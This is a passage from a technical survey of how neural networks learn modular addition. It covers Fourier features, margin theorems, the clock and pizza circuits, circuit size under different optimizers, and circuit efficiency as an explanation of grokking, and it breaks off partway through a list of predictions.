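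The starting weights matter even more under one-hot encoding, where every frequency is equally strong and the encoding doesn't set the order in which they are learned. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 neurons on a 23-position clock with this encoding. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. The researchers also proved, in a simplified model, that a neuron's final frequency depends on the size and alignment of its random starting weights at each frequency, so the seed determines which neuron learns which frequency.

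*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes an earlier analysis for assuming that Fourier waves are relevant to modular addition. AGF is open to some of the same criticism, since researchers had found Fourier features in trained networks before Kunin and colleagues derived them. However, writing weights as sums of waves is only a change of coordinates that works for any weights. Kunin and colleagues derived the preference for one frequency per neuron, and the encoding strengths that set the predicted order can be computed before training.

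### The order of the parts and the choice of algorithm

Rank and its extensions predict the order in which a network learns the parts of a solution much better than they predict which algorithm it ends up with. As with spectral bias, the order can still determine the final function if training stops early or several solutions fit the data. But rank can't distinguish the copying rules from the average in the two-bit example, because each is a single row of weights and so has rank one.

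The experiment on in-context linear regression has the same limitation. Kunin and colleagues applied AGF to a simplified transformer in which each attention head learns one direction of variation in the inputs, starting with the direction of greatest variance. After k stages, the network fits a line using only the first k directions. If training stopped there, the network would have a different algorithm from the one it would eventually learn. But the training tasks came from an unlimited supply, so the network had no fixed set of lines to memorize, and the experiment doesn't test whether a network memorizes lines or fits them.

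We could in principle rank whole algorithms by how many units they need. If one candidate needs fewer attention heads than another and both fit the training data, a network that adds one head at a time should reach the smaller candidate first and stop there. But in the parentheses experiment, some transformers learned the nesting algorithm, although the counting algorithm probably needs fewer units. This result limits how far the theory applies but doesn't refute it, because the theory covers learning only in two-layer networks with small starting weights.

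Adding a sequence of numbers on a clock shows especially clearly the difference between the order in which a network learns and the algorithm it learns. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended AGF to longer sums and to other operations, such as combining rotations and reflections. A two-layer network has to combine all the numbers at once, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with how many numbers there are. For eight numbers on a 20-position clock, the paper's construction uses 11,520 neurons. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can instead keep a running total, and a deeper network can add the numbers in pairs and then add the results.

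These are three different algorithms for the same function, and all can use the same Fourier features. Marchetti and colleagues derived the order of learning only for the two-layer network. They showed that the other two solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Trained recurrent networks did, however, develop some of the expected structure.

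## Small weights and the Fourier algorithm for modular addition

Networks that compute the same function can have different weight norms. For modular addition, weight norm gives an unusually exact prediction of what a network learns. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. In the work below, p is usually prime.

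### Adding with angles

The Fourier algorithm places the number a on a circle at an angle of 360° × ka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72°. The algorithm adds 3 and 4 by turning 216° and then another 288°. The total is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

The network scores each possible answer c and outputs the highest-scoring one. Each frequency k contributes cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The scores for 3 + 4 on the five-position clock are as follows:

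| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to get every sum right, but adding the second widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.69 to 2.5. Adding frequencies matters more on larger clocks. With p = 71, frequency 1 alone leaves a gap of only 0.004, because neighboring positions are 5° apart.

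A network can do all this by storing the sine and cosine for each number and combining them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, without handling angles directly. Trained networks combine these values in more than one way, including the circuits that Zhong and colleagues call the clock and the pizza.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, discovered the algorithm by reverse-engineering a trained one-layer transformer, before any theory had predicted it. The transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs, with weight decay. It used only five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing those frequencies from the scores reduced performance to chance, while removing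 everything else cut the error by 70%. Training with four other random seeds produced the same algorithm, but each run used a different set of three or four frequencies.

Any theory of why networks learn this algorithm therefore came after the result, so its value depends on whether it could have predicted other results.

### From weight decay to the largest margin

The margin of a network is the smallest gap, over all training pairs, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. Larger weights produce larger scores, so margins can be compared only between networks with the same weight norm.

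Training here minimizes the cross-entropy plus a small constant λ times a power of the weight norm. The cross-entropy is an error measure that shrinks roughly as e^(−gap) when the gap is large. If λ is tiny, the weights grow large before the penalty stops them. By then, nearly all the remaining error comes from the pairs with the smallest gap. A network with a large margin for its norm can reduce that error while keeping the penalty low. In 2019, Colin Wei and colleagues proved that as λ goes to zero, the best solution's margin at norm 1 approaches the largest possible value. The theorem covers many kinds of network, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the best solution.

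In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani and colleagues worked out the largest margin for a network with one hidden layer. Its score for answer c is

f(a, b)[c] = Σ_i (u_i(a) + v_i(b))² w_i(c).

Each neuron has three lists of p weights. It adds its weight for a to its weight for b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by its output weight for c. Every setting of these weights is a candidate algorithm, so the researchers did not have to draw up a list.

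Here, the size of the weights means their L2,3 norm, which is computed by taking the ordinary norm of each neuron's weights, cubing it, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. Cubing suits this network because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. One neuron of size 2 therefore produces as much output as eight copies of size 1, and both arrangements have an L2,3 norm of 2. Their ordinary norms are 2 and 2.83.

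### The certificate pair

The margin depends on the worst training pair, which makes it hard to maximize directly. The proof instead uses a certificate pair, consisting of a network θ* of norm 1 and a probability distribution q* over the training pairs, that meets two conditions:

1. No network of norm 1 has a larger average gap under q* than θ* has.
2. No other distribution gives θ* a smaller average gap than q* does.

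The average gap of θ* under q* equals its smallest gap by the second condition. Any other network's smallest gap is at most its average gap under q*, which is at most the average gap of θ* by the first condition. So θ* has the largest margin.

All pairs play the same role in modular addition, so Morwani and colleagues guessed that q* makes them equally likely. They also replaced the best wrong score with the average of all the wrong scores, which increases the gap unless all the wrong scores are equal. The average gap is then a sum of contributions from individual neurons, so the networks that maximize it contain only the best neurons.

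To find the best neuron, expand its square into u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). The first two terms make no difference on average, because for any fixed a, the answer a + b takes every value equally often. Next, write each list of weights as a sum of waves. Products of waves with different frequencies also average to zero, which leaves a contribution of

4/((p − 1)p²) × Σ_k U_k V_k W_k cos(φ_k).

Here U_k, V_k and W_k are the strengths of frequency k in the three lists, and k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The angle φ_k is the first wave's phase plus the second's minus the third's. Changing the phases doesn't change the size of the weights, so the best neuron has phases that make φ_k zero.

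The neuron's size limits the sum of the squared strengths. Under that limit, the total is largest when all the weight is on one frequency. Splitting the weight equally between two frequencies gives only 71% of the maximum, by the same calculation as for a dormant neuron's utility.

The last step is to build a network from such neurons. Two neurons can multiply x and y, since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Expanding cos(a + b − c) gives four products of three factors each, so eight neurons per frequency are enough. With all frequencies equally strong, the scores follow the pattern in the last column of the table, with (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. The wrong answers tie, and the gap between the right and wrong answers is the same for every input pair, so the network meets both conditions.

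### The theorem and a lookup table

The theorem applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons that train on every possible pair. Their largest margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

For p = 71, this is 0.272/(8.43 × 70), or about 0.00046. In any network that reaches it, each neuron's three lists are cosine waves with the same frequency and amplitude, and the phases of the two input waves add up to the output wave's phase. Each of the 35 frequencies appears in at least one neuron, because the wrong answers could not all tie if one were missing.

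These conditions exclude many networks that add perfectly. Morwani and colleagues describe one that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair of numbers. Together, the two neurons output 1 for the right answer to their pair and 0 in every other case. With the best balance of weights within each neuron, the lookup table's margin is 2/(3√3 p²). For p = 71 this is about 0.000076, a sixth of the maximum. To reach a gap of 10, the lookup table needs an L2,3 norm of about 51, while the best Fourier network needs 28.

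Both networks answer all 5,041 sums correctly, so they compute the same function, and testing them on held-out pairs can't distinguish them. The theorem is therefore about which algorithm a network uses, not whether it generalizes. Its prediction is also hard to meet because it specifies both a number and the shape of every neuron's weights.

### Parity and groups

Morwani and colleagues applied the same method to sparse parity, the product of k relevant bits among n. Their network raises each neuron's total to the power k, and the norm uses the exponent k + 1. At the largest margin, every active neuron has weights of equal size on the k relevant bits and zero weight on the others. For k = 4, the predicted margin is about 0.61, and a trained network with 40 neurons and ten input bits approached it. Because the activation depends on k, some of the task is built into the network.

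The other extension is to groups. A group is a collection of operations that you can chain and undo, such as the 120 ways to reorder five cards. A representation assigns each operation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to chaining the operations. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. On a clock, the irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies.

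For groups that satisfy a technical condition, the largest margin again requires each neuron to use one irreducible representation, and the network as a whole to use all of them except the trivial one. The condition holds for the groups of permutations of up to five items, and networks trained on the groups for three, four and five items approached the predicted margins. For groups that don't satisfy the condition, each neuron still uses one representation, but some representations may be absent from the network.

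In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks trained on reorderings of five and six items and described their circuits using subgroups (smaller groups inside the full one). Researchers can therefore disagree about the algorithm even when a prediction about the weights is correct.

### What trained networks did

Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons with a squared activation on all input pairs for p = 71, with a small penalty on the L2,3 norm. The margin approached the value the theorem predicts. In almost every neuron, the input weights had nearly all their power at one frequency, and the neurons were spread about evenly over the frequencies. This was a real test, because gradient descent could have stopped at a worse solution, but the researchers had chosen the activation and the penalty to match the theorem.

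They also trained a more ordinary network, with ReLU neurons and a penalty on the ordinary norm. It too used all the frequencies about equally, but a typical neuron had only about 90% of its power at its main frequency. One likely reason is that gradient descent also pushes a ReLU neuron's weights toward multiples of its frequency, even if that frequency is pure, as He and colleagues calculated for large p.

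Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that squaring is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU. They trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. The network therefore relied on the part of ReLU that gives the same output for x and −x, a symmetry that squaring shares.

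The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied fit the theorem less well. Most of their neurons did mainly use one frequency, but each network used only a few frequencies in total. Accuracy doesn't require more frequencies, since *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a wide enough ReLU network can add correctly with any chosen set of nonzero frequencies.

### How much depends on the norm

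Morwani and colleagues chose the exponent 3 because it lets them combine the best neurons freely, which the proof requires. This penalty is non-standard, according to He and colleagues. With the ordinary norm, putting all the weight into one squared neuron would give the largest average gap. Since a square is never negative, that neuron would rank the answers in the same order for every sum, so it could not add and this certificate would fail.

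The requirement to use every frequency also depends on the norm. For p = 71, one network could use all 35 frequencies and another only 1, 5, 14, 17 and 25, both with eight equally large neurons per frequency. If each frequency contributes a cosine of height 1, the smallest gap is 35.5 for the first network and 3.3 for the second. At a fixed norm, however, the height of each cosine falls as the number of frequencies F grows, in proportion to 1/F under the L2,3 norm and 1/F^1.5 under the ordinary norm.

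| | 35 frequencies | 5 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap ÷ F (L2,3 norm) | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| Smallest gap ÷ F^1.5 (ordinary norm) | 0.17 | 0.30 |

So under the ordinary norm, five frequencies give a margin about 1.7 times as large as all 35 do. A preference for small weights can favor either five frequencies or all 35, depending on how one measures the size of the weights.

The choice of norm still isn't arbitrary, because its exponent can be matched to how the network's output scales with its weights. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four, so the matching exponent is 2, which gives the ordinary norm. That fits the even spread of frequencies in the ReLU network. A transformer multiplies more layers together, so its output grows faster than the square of the weights. Ordinary weight decay might therefore favor the smaller number of frequencies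 that Nanda and colleagues found there. But the theorem doesn't cover transformers, and this explanation of the difference was proposed after the results were known.

### Margin or early growth

Single-frequency neurons can be explained by margins or by the way small weights grow. The earlier result from He and colleagues about starting weights, like Kunin and colleagues' analysis, derives these neurons from that growth, without weight decay. Finding single-frequency neurons therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

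Some evidence favors early growth. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a network of squared neurons on about half of the possible sums, using plain gradient descent with a squared error and no weight decay. The network still learned periodic weights whose phases approximately followed the rule in Morwani and colleagues' theorem. Wei and colleagues' result can't explain this, because Gromov didn't penalize the weights. Nanda and colleagues' transformers, however, did not learn the Fourier algorithm without weight decay or some substitute. Some generalized with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training rather than penalizing the weights. Cosines at five to nine frequencies accounted for most of the variation in these transformers' scores.

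Later work has extended both explanations. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the margin theorem to sums of k numbers, using the exponent k + 1 in the norm. The number of neurons its theorem requires grows quickly, from 280 for two numbers to 4,480 for four when p = 71. For early growth, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes squared neurons for any finite group. In its simplified model of early training, random starting weights lead each neuron to a single irreducible representation with probability one. A later stage increases the margin by enlarging the neurons without changing their direction.

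The result for squared neurons doesn't carry over to every ReLU neuron. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proved that a lone ReLU neuron trained without weight decay can stop responding to any input, or can memorize one sum. In both cases, its weights can be spread equally over all frequencies. The starting weights that lead to these outcomes have a positive probability, though the proof doesn't show that they are common. One neuron can't solve the task anyway, and the margin theorem doesn't apply to a network this narrow.

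Changing the penalty could help distinguish the two explanations. One could train the same wide network of squared neurons twice from the same small starting weights, once with a weak L2,3 penalty and once with a weak penalty on the ordinary norm. If early growth determines which frequencies remain, both networks should keep nearly all of them. If training continues toward the largest margin, the network with the ordinary-norm penalty should drop many of them, although this could take a very long time because the penalty is weak.

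## One algorithm, many circuits: what small weights leave open

Even if small weights explain why networks learn the Fourier algorithm, they may not explain the details of how networks implement it. Networks that add with angles still differ in how they combine the two angles, and in which frequencies and how many neurons they use.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues found two ways of combining the angles. Both start from the points for a and b on the circle, at angles wa and wb, where w = 360° × k/p. In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies the points' coordinates to find the total angle, which leads to the score given earlier for answer c:

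clock: cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. On the five-position clock with frequency 1, the numbers 3 and 4 lie at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint is at 252°. 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 5 and lie at 0° and 144°, so their midpoint is at 72°. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the center, but doubling either angle gives 144°, the position of the answer 2. Each answer has its own line through the center, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

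The midpoint moves toward the center as the two numbers move apart on the circle, so the pizza score has an extra factor:

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This factor is 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2. On a 59-position clock with frequency 1, it is below 0.03 for numbers 29 positions apart, which makes their sum hard to read. Several frequencies help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, it got 33% of all sums right. With three circles, it got 91% right. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

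### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues use two statistics to classify trained networks. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two points. It is close to 1 in a pizza network because only the average of the points matters. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low in a pizza network because the difference largely determines the score. Their example pizza network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, and their example clock network had 0.33 and 0.85.

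Checking which formula fits the scores better would be easier, but a formula can fit well even when the network uses the other algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in pure pizza scores, and vice versa. This figure follows from the extra factor in the pizza formula, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Over all pairs, the factor averages about 2/π and its square averages about 1/2, so the squared correlation between the two formulas is (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81.

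A formula can fit a network's scores better than its rival and still describe the wrong algorithm. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer of the kind that learns the pizza algorithm. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its scores, and the pizza formula 86%. But a ReLU neuron's output is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the pizza algorithm depends on the absolute value. For the part of the scores that came from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 85%.

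Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. This second frequency raises the right answer's score where the pizza factor is close to zero. The network was running the pizza algorithm with a correction for its worst cases, and the correction made its output resemble the clock algorithm's.

### What makes networks switch

To find out when networks learn each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. They call the share of ordinary attention the attention rate. One-layer transformers mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock algorithm.

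Zhong and colleagues suggest that the clock algorithm depends on attention to perform multiplication, while wider networks rely more on their linear layers. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't involve a simplicity measure.

The measures covered so far don't clearly predict the switch either. Both algorithms compute the same function, so degree and sensitivity can't distinguish them. The formulas also have the same length at every width, so formula length can't explain why width matters.

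Weight norm might explain which algorithm a network learns. If each frequency has the same strength in both algorithms, the clock's gap between right and wrong answers is at least as large as the pizza's on every pair of inputs, because the extra factor in the pizza's scores never exceeds 1. A preference for large margins would therefore favor the pizza algorithm only where its circuit can produce its scores with sufficiently smaller weights. Zhong and colleagues did not calculate the best margin for each algorithm at each width and attention rate. Doing so would show whether the ranking reverses where trained networks switch algorithms.

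Clock and pizza are also not the only candidates. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of them to future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular arrangements as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Some circular networks may also combine the two algorithms, with a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another.

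### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza are versions of a single algorithm. The paper relates this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

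Numbers that leave the same remainder after division by a given number form a coset. On a 66-position clock, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six positions, so a neuron tuned to it responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. On a 67-position clock, no two positions fall at exactly the same point in the wave's cycle, but the neuron still responds similarly to numbers at nearby points. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, neurons at a few frequencies each respond when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset, and the output layer finds the number that the responding neurons' cosets share. Clock and pizza would then differ only in how they implement this algorithm.

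In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the inputs to the neurons in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. At a given frequency, these inputs formed the same disc of averaged points as in a pizza network, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Across hundreds of networks, neither of Zhong and colleagues' statistics always separated networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

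In their own data, gradient symmetricity was still clearly distributed differently in the two kinds of network, and some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the total angle, as in a clock. These networks may therefore use mainly the pizza algorithm, with some of the clock algorithm mixed in.

Simplicity has to explain the switch between clock and pizza only if we count them as two algorithms. The explanation must then identify the simpler one at each width and attention rate. If we count them as one algorithm, the switch is only a change of circuit, and an explanation that ranks algorithms makes no prediction about it. Both choices are defensible, but someone who chooses after seeing the results can defend almost any simplicity measure by merging two algorithms whenever the measure ranks them wrongly.

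### Why no frequency is simpler than another

We can prove that a large class of simplicity measures don't predict which frequencies a network will use. Suppose p is prime, and multiply every number in the addition table mod p by the same nonzero number m. If a + b = c, then ma + mb = mc, so the table still contains the same equations. With p = 5 and m = 2, for example, 3 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4. But the frequencies change. In this example, a wave with frequency 1 becomes a wave with frequency 2, and vice versa. For any prime p and any two frequencies, there is an m that turns the first into the second.

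With one-hot inputs, renaming the numbers in this way only rearranges the weights within the network's matrices. It doesn't change the weight norm, the ranks, the margin or the number of nonzero weights, so no measure that ignores the names of the numbers can rank one frequency above another. Independent random starting weights don't favor a frequency either, since every rearrangement of them is equally likely. If the network trains on the full table, each frequency has the same chance of being learned, and the random seed determines which ones are.

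When a network trains on only some of the pairs, renaming produces a different training set, so a particular split may favor certain frequencies. Over many random splits, all frequencies are again equally likely. Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers whose seeds set both the starting weights and the split, and the learned frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values.

Within a single neuron, the starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate. In the simplified model of He and colleagues, if all frequencies start with the same strength, the one whose input and output waves happen to be most closely aligned at the start grows fastest and remains the strongest.

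The symmetry allows preferences for certain combinations of frequencies. After renaming, a frequency's double is still its double, so the pairing that Yip and colleagues found is compatible with the symmetry. The symmetry also allows a preference for a particular number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn nearly all frequencies, but that adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input) reduces the number to a handful. They don't know why, but ordinary weight decay might be responsible, as it might be in transformers.

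The argument also holds only if p is prime. On the 66-position clock, frequency 11 repeats every six positions, so no renaming can turn it into frequency 1, which repeats only after 66. McCracken and colleagues found that networks on this clock tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. An uneven encoding of the inputs also breaks the symmetry, which is why Kunin and colleagues could predict an order of learning.

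### Group representations

In groups other than clocks, the counterparts of frequencies, called irreducible representations, can differ in size, so a simplicity measure can rank them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine reorderings of five items. This group has six irreducible representations apart from the trivial one. The smallest, the sign representation, assigns +1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Of the other five, two use matrices with four rows, two use matrices with five, and one uses matrices with six.

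Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices and to learn none with more than four rows, since four are enough to tell all 120 reorderings apart. In 50 runs with different seeds, networks most often learned the sign representation and one of the four-row representations, called the standard representation. They also commonly learned five-row representations, but never the six-row one. Networks tended to learn smaller matrices, but without the predicted cutoff at four rows.

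The order of learning gave a similar result. On average, networks learned the sign representation first. It is easy to learn but not very useful, because knowing whether the answer is even or odd still leaves 60 possibilities. The others did not appear in strict order of size.

The two four-row representations make a sharper comparison. The second is the standard representation with the matrix of every odd reordering multiplied by −1, so the two are the same size. The network scores an answer by adding up the diagonal of a matrix, which gives 4 for the right answer with either representation. The best wrong answer scores 2 with the standard representation and 1 with the second, so the gap is 2 for the standard and 3 for the second. Chughtai and colleagues note that the second therefore performs better at a fixed weight norm, but networks learned the standard one more often.

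This counts against a simple ranking by weight norm, but networks also combine representations. The wrong answers that score 2 under the standard representation differ from the right answer by a single swap, so they have the opposite sign. Adding the sign representation at half strength lowers their scores and raises the smallest gap to 3. Since networks usually learn the sign representation early, the standard representation may no longer be at a disadvantage by the time they learn it. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this.

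Their expectation about matrix size is still a good example of a simplicity prediction that was testable and turned out to be wrong. The number of matrix rows was a natural measure, and they reported that it didn't work instead of replacing it with one that did. They left open whether a better measure exists.

### Equalizing the learning signal

The number of neurons that carry out the algorithm can vary even when the weight norm hardly does. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, holding out 40% of the pairs. They asked whether the learning rule affects the size of the circuit. A learning rule combines a method for assigning error signals to neurons with an optimizer that turns those signals into weight changes.

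They call the size of the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights its credit. Ordinary training gives some neurons much more credit than others. If g_j is the gradient for neuron j and ḡ is the average credit in the layer, their intervention replaces g_j with

(g_j / |g_j|) × ((1 − β)|g_j| + βḡ).

At β = 0 the gradients are unchanged. At β = 1 every neuron with a nonzero gradient gets the same credit, but each gradient keeps its direction. Sager and colleagues applied this to the first hidden layer and kept the data, starting weights and optimizer the same.

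The measure of circuit size was the effective neuron count, (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j², where a_j is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. If 128 of 256 neurons have the same nonzero norm and the rest have norm zero, the count is 128.

| | Ordinary training | Equalized credit |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons (of 256) | 154 | 254 |
| Nearly unused neurons | 84 | 0 |
| Weight norm | 26.10 | 26.65 |
| Average margin | 5.02 | 5.15 |
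| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The training loss also stayed within a few percent. The margin here is the average over the training pairs, not the smallest gap. The output of a network with three layers of weights grows roughly with the cube of the weights' size, so the equalized network's margin would be about 4% smaller at equal norm. Weight norm therefore favors the smaller circuit only slightly, even though the two circuits differ by 100 effective neurons. The drop in test accuracy means the equalized network got about nine of the 384 held-out sums wrong instead of one.

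Measuring only outgoing weights could exaggerate the change, because you can shrink a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights and enlarge its incoming ones without affecting the output. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed neurons one at a time and measured how the right answer's score changed. By this measure, the effective share of the layer rose from 42% to 80%.

### Did the algorithm stay the same?

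To rule out a switch to the pizza algorithm, Sager and colleagues measured how much adding the pizza formula improved the fit of the clock formula. It explained at most another 0.12% of the variation, compared with 19% for pure pizza scores. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run. This agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding that plain networks are far from the pizza pattern when they receive the two numbers side by side, as these did.

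The clock formula explained only 57% of the variation in scores after ordinary training and 42% after equalization. In both cases, the fitted formula alone still gave the right answer for every held-out pair, and the unexplained variation had little in common across seeds. These results make a second shared algorithm unlikely, but don't identify everything the networks compute.

The equalized networks also relied on more frequencies. With only the six strongest of the 15 input frequencies left, accuracy was 86% after ordinary training and 69% after equalization. The algorithm stayed the same only if we don't count the number of frequencies as part of it.

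### What controls circuit size

Sager and colleagues traced the difference to how the optimizer, Adam, handled weight decay. Their ordinary training adds weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescales the total, so a neuron with little credit still takes steps of normal size, but those steps mostly shrink its weights. When the researchers adjusted only each neuron's weight decay to match its credit, the effective count again rose to about 254. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of credit to weight decay unchanged, the count stayed at about 147.

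Results from other optimizers also fit this account. Seven more optimizers, run with the same kind of weight decay, produced circuits of about 120 to 157 effective neurons. Nero, which rescales each neuron's gradient separately and uses no weight decay, produced about 252. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, produced about 233 even without equalization.

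The small circuits formed before the networks generalized. Under ordinary training, nearly all neurons were in use when the networks first fitted the training data, but only 151 to 172 were still in use by the time test accuracy reached 95%. This is the reverse of saddle-to-saddle learning, in which a network starts with almost no active units and adds them. When a trained network was switched to equalized credit, its circuit spread over more than 95% of the layer within 300 epochs (passes through the training data). Without a switch, both kinds of circuit kept their size through 200,000 epochs.

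The difference affects pruning and retraining. After ordinary training, Sager and colleagues could remove 62% of the neurons, starting with those with the smallest outgoing weights, before test accuracy fell below 90%. After equalization, they could remove only 20%. Networks with the smaller circuits also adapted to subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for those with the larger ones, largely because they had unused neurons available.

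A defender of weight norm could describe equalizing credit as, in effect, giving each neuron its own strength of weight decay, so that training favors a small weighted norm instead of the ordinary one. That description is fairly accurate, but nobody could use the weighted norm to predict the circuit before training, because its coefficients depend on each neuron's credit, which changes at every step.

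## Memorizing or generalizing: circuit efficiency and grokking

Two circuits of very different size can have almost the same weight norm if they carry out the same algorithm, but memorizing a long list of sums takes much larger weights than computing them. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this difference in weight size to explain grokking. They derived new predictions from their explanation before running the experiments, which makes it easier to judge than an explanation fitted to a known circuit.

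### Circuit efficiency

A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. Weight decay favors efficient circuits for the same reason it favors large margins. If two circuits both fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other can lower the total loss (the cross-entropy plus the weight penalty).

According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough for grokking: the training data allows both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly. Under these conditions, the network memorizes first and later replaces the memorizing circuit with the generalizing one.

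They illustrated this with a simulation containing two fixed tables of answers. Both were right on the training data, but only one, the generalizing table, was also right on the test data. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the generalizing table needed half as much weight norm but grew more slowly, the test loss fell long after the training loss. The test loss never fell when the generalizing table needed more weight norm than the other, and the delay vanished when both grew equally fast. The simulation has the three conditions built in, so it can't show that real networks meet them.

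### The critical dataset size

Suppose a network has fitted D examples and we add one more. If the network already gets the new example right, its weights can stay as they are. Otherwise, it needs a larger weight norm to fit the example. A generalizing circuit therefore needs the same weight norm at any dataset size, while a memorizing circuit needs a larger one with nearly every added example. Memorizing presumably needs a smaller norm for a handful of examples, so at some dataset size the two circuits need the same norm. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size, D_crit.

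The lookup table and the Fourier network from the margin theorem give a worked example. A table that stores only D training pairs has a margin of 2/(3√3 D) at an L2,3 norm of 1. The best Fourier network has a margin of √(2/27)/(√p (p − 1)), whatever D is. The two are equal at

D_crit = √(2p) × (p − 1).

For p = 71, this is about 834 of the 5,041 possible pairs. The norms each network needs for a gap of 10 are as follows:

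| Training pairs | Lookup table | Fourier network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.7 | 27.9 |
| 500 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 834 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 2,000 | 37.3 | 27.9 |
| 5,041 | 50.8 | 27.9 |

The exact number depends on which circuits we compare and which norm we use, but not on the strength of weight decay. A more efficient way to memorize would raise it. With the ordinary norm and the five-frequency network described earlier, the two circuits have equal norms at only about 320 pairs.

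### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues made four predictions:

1. As the training set grows, memorizing circuits need a larger norm to produce the same scores, but generalizing circuits do not.
2. A network that has generalized will revert to memorizing if it continues training on a subset well below D_crit. Its final test accuracy should drop sharply as the subset size passes D_crit. They call this ungrokking.
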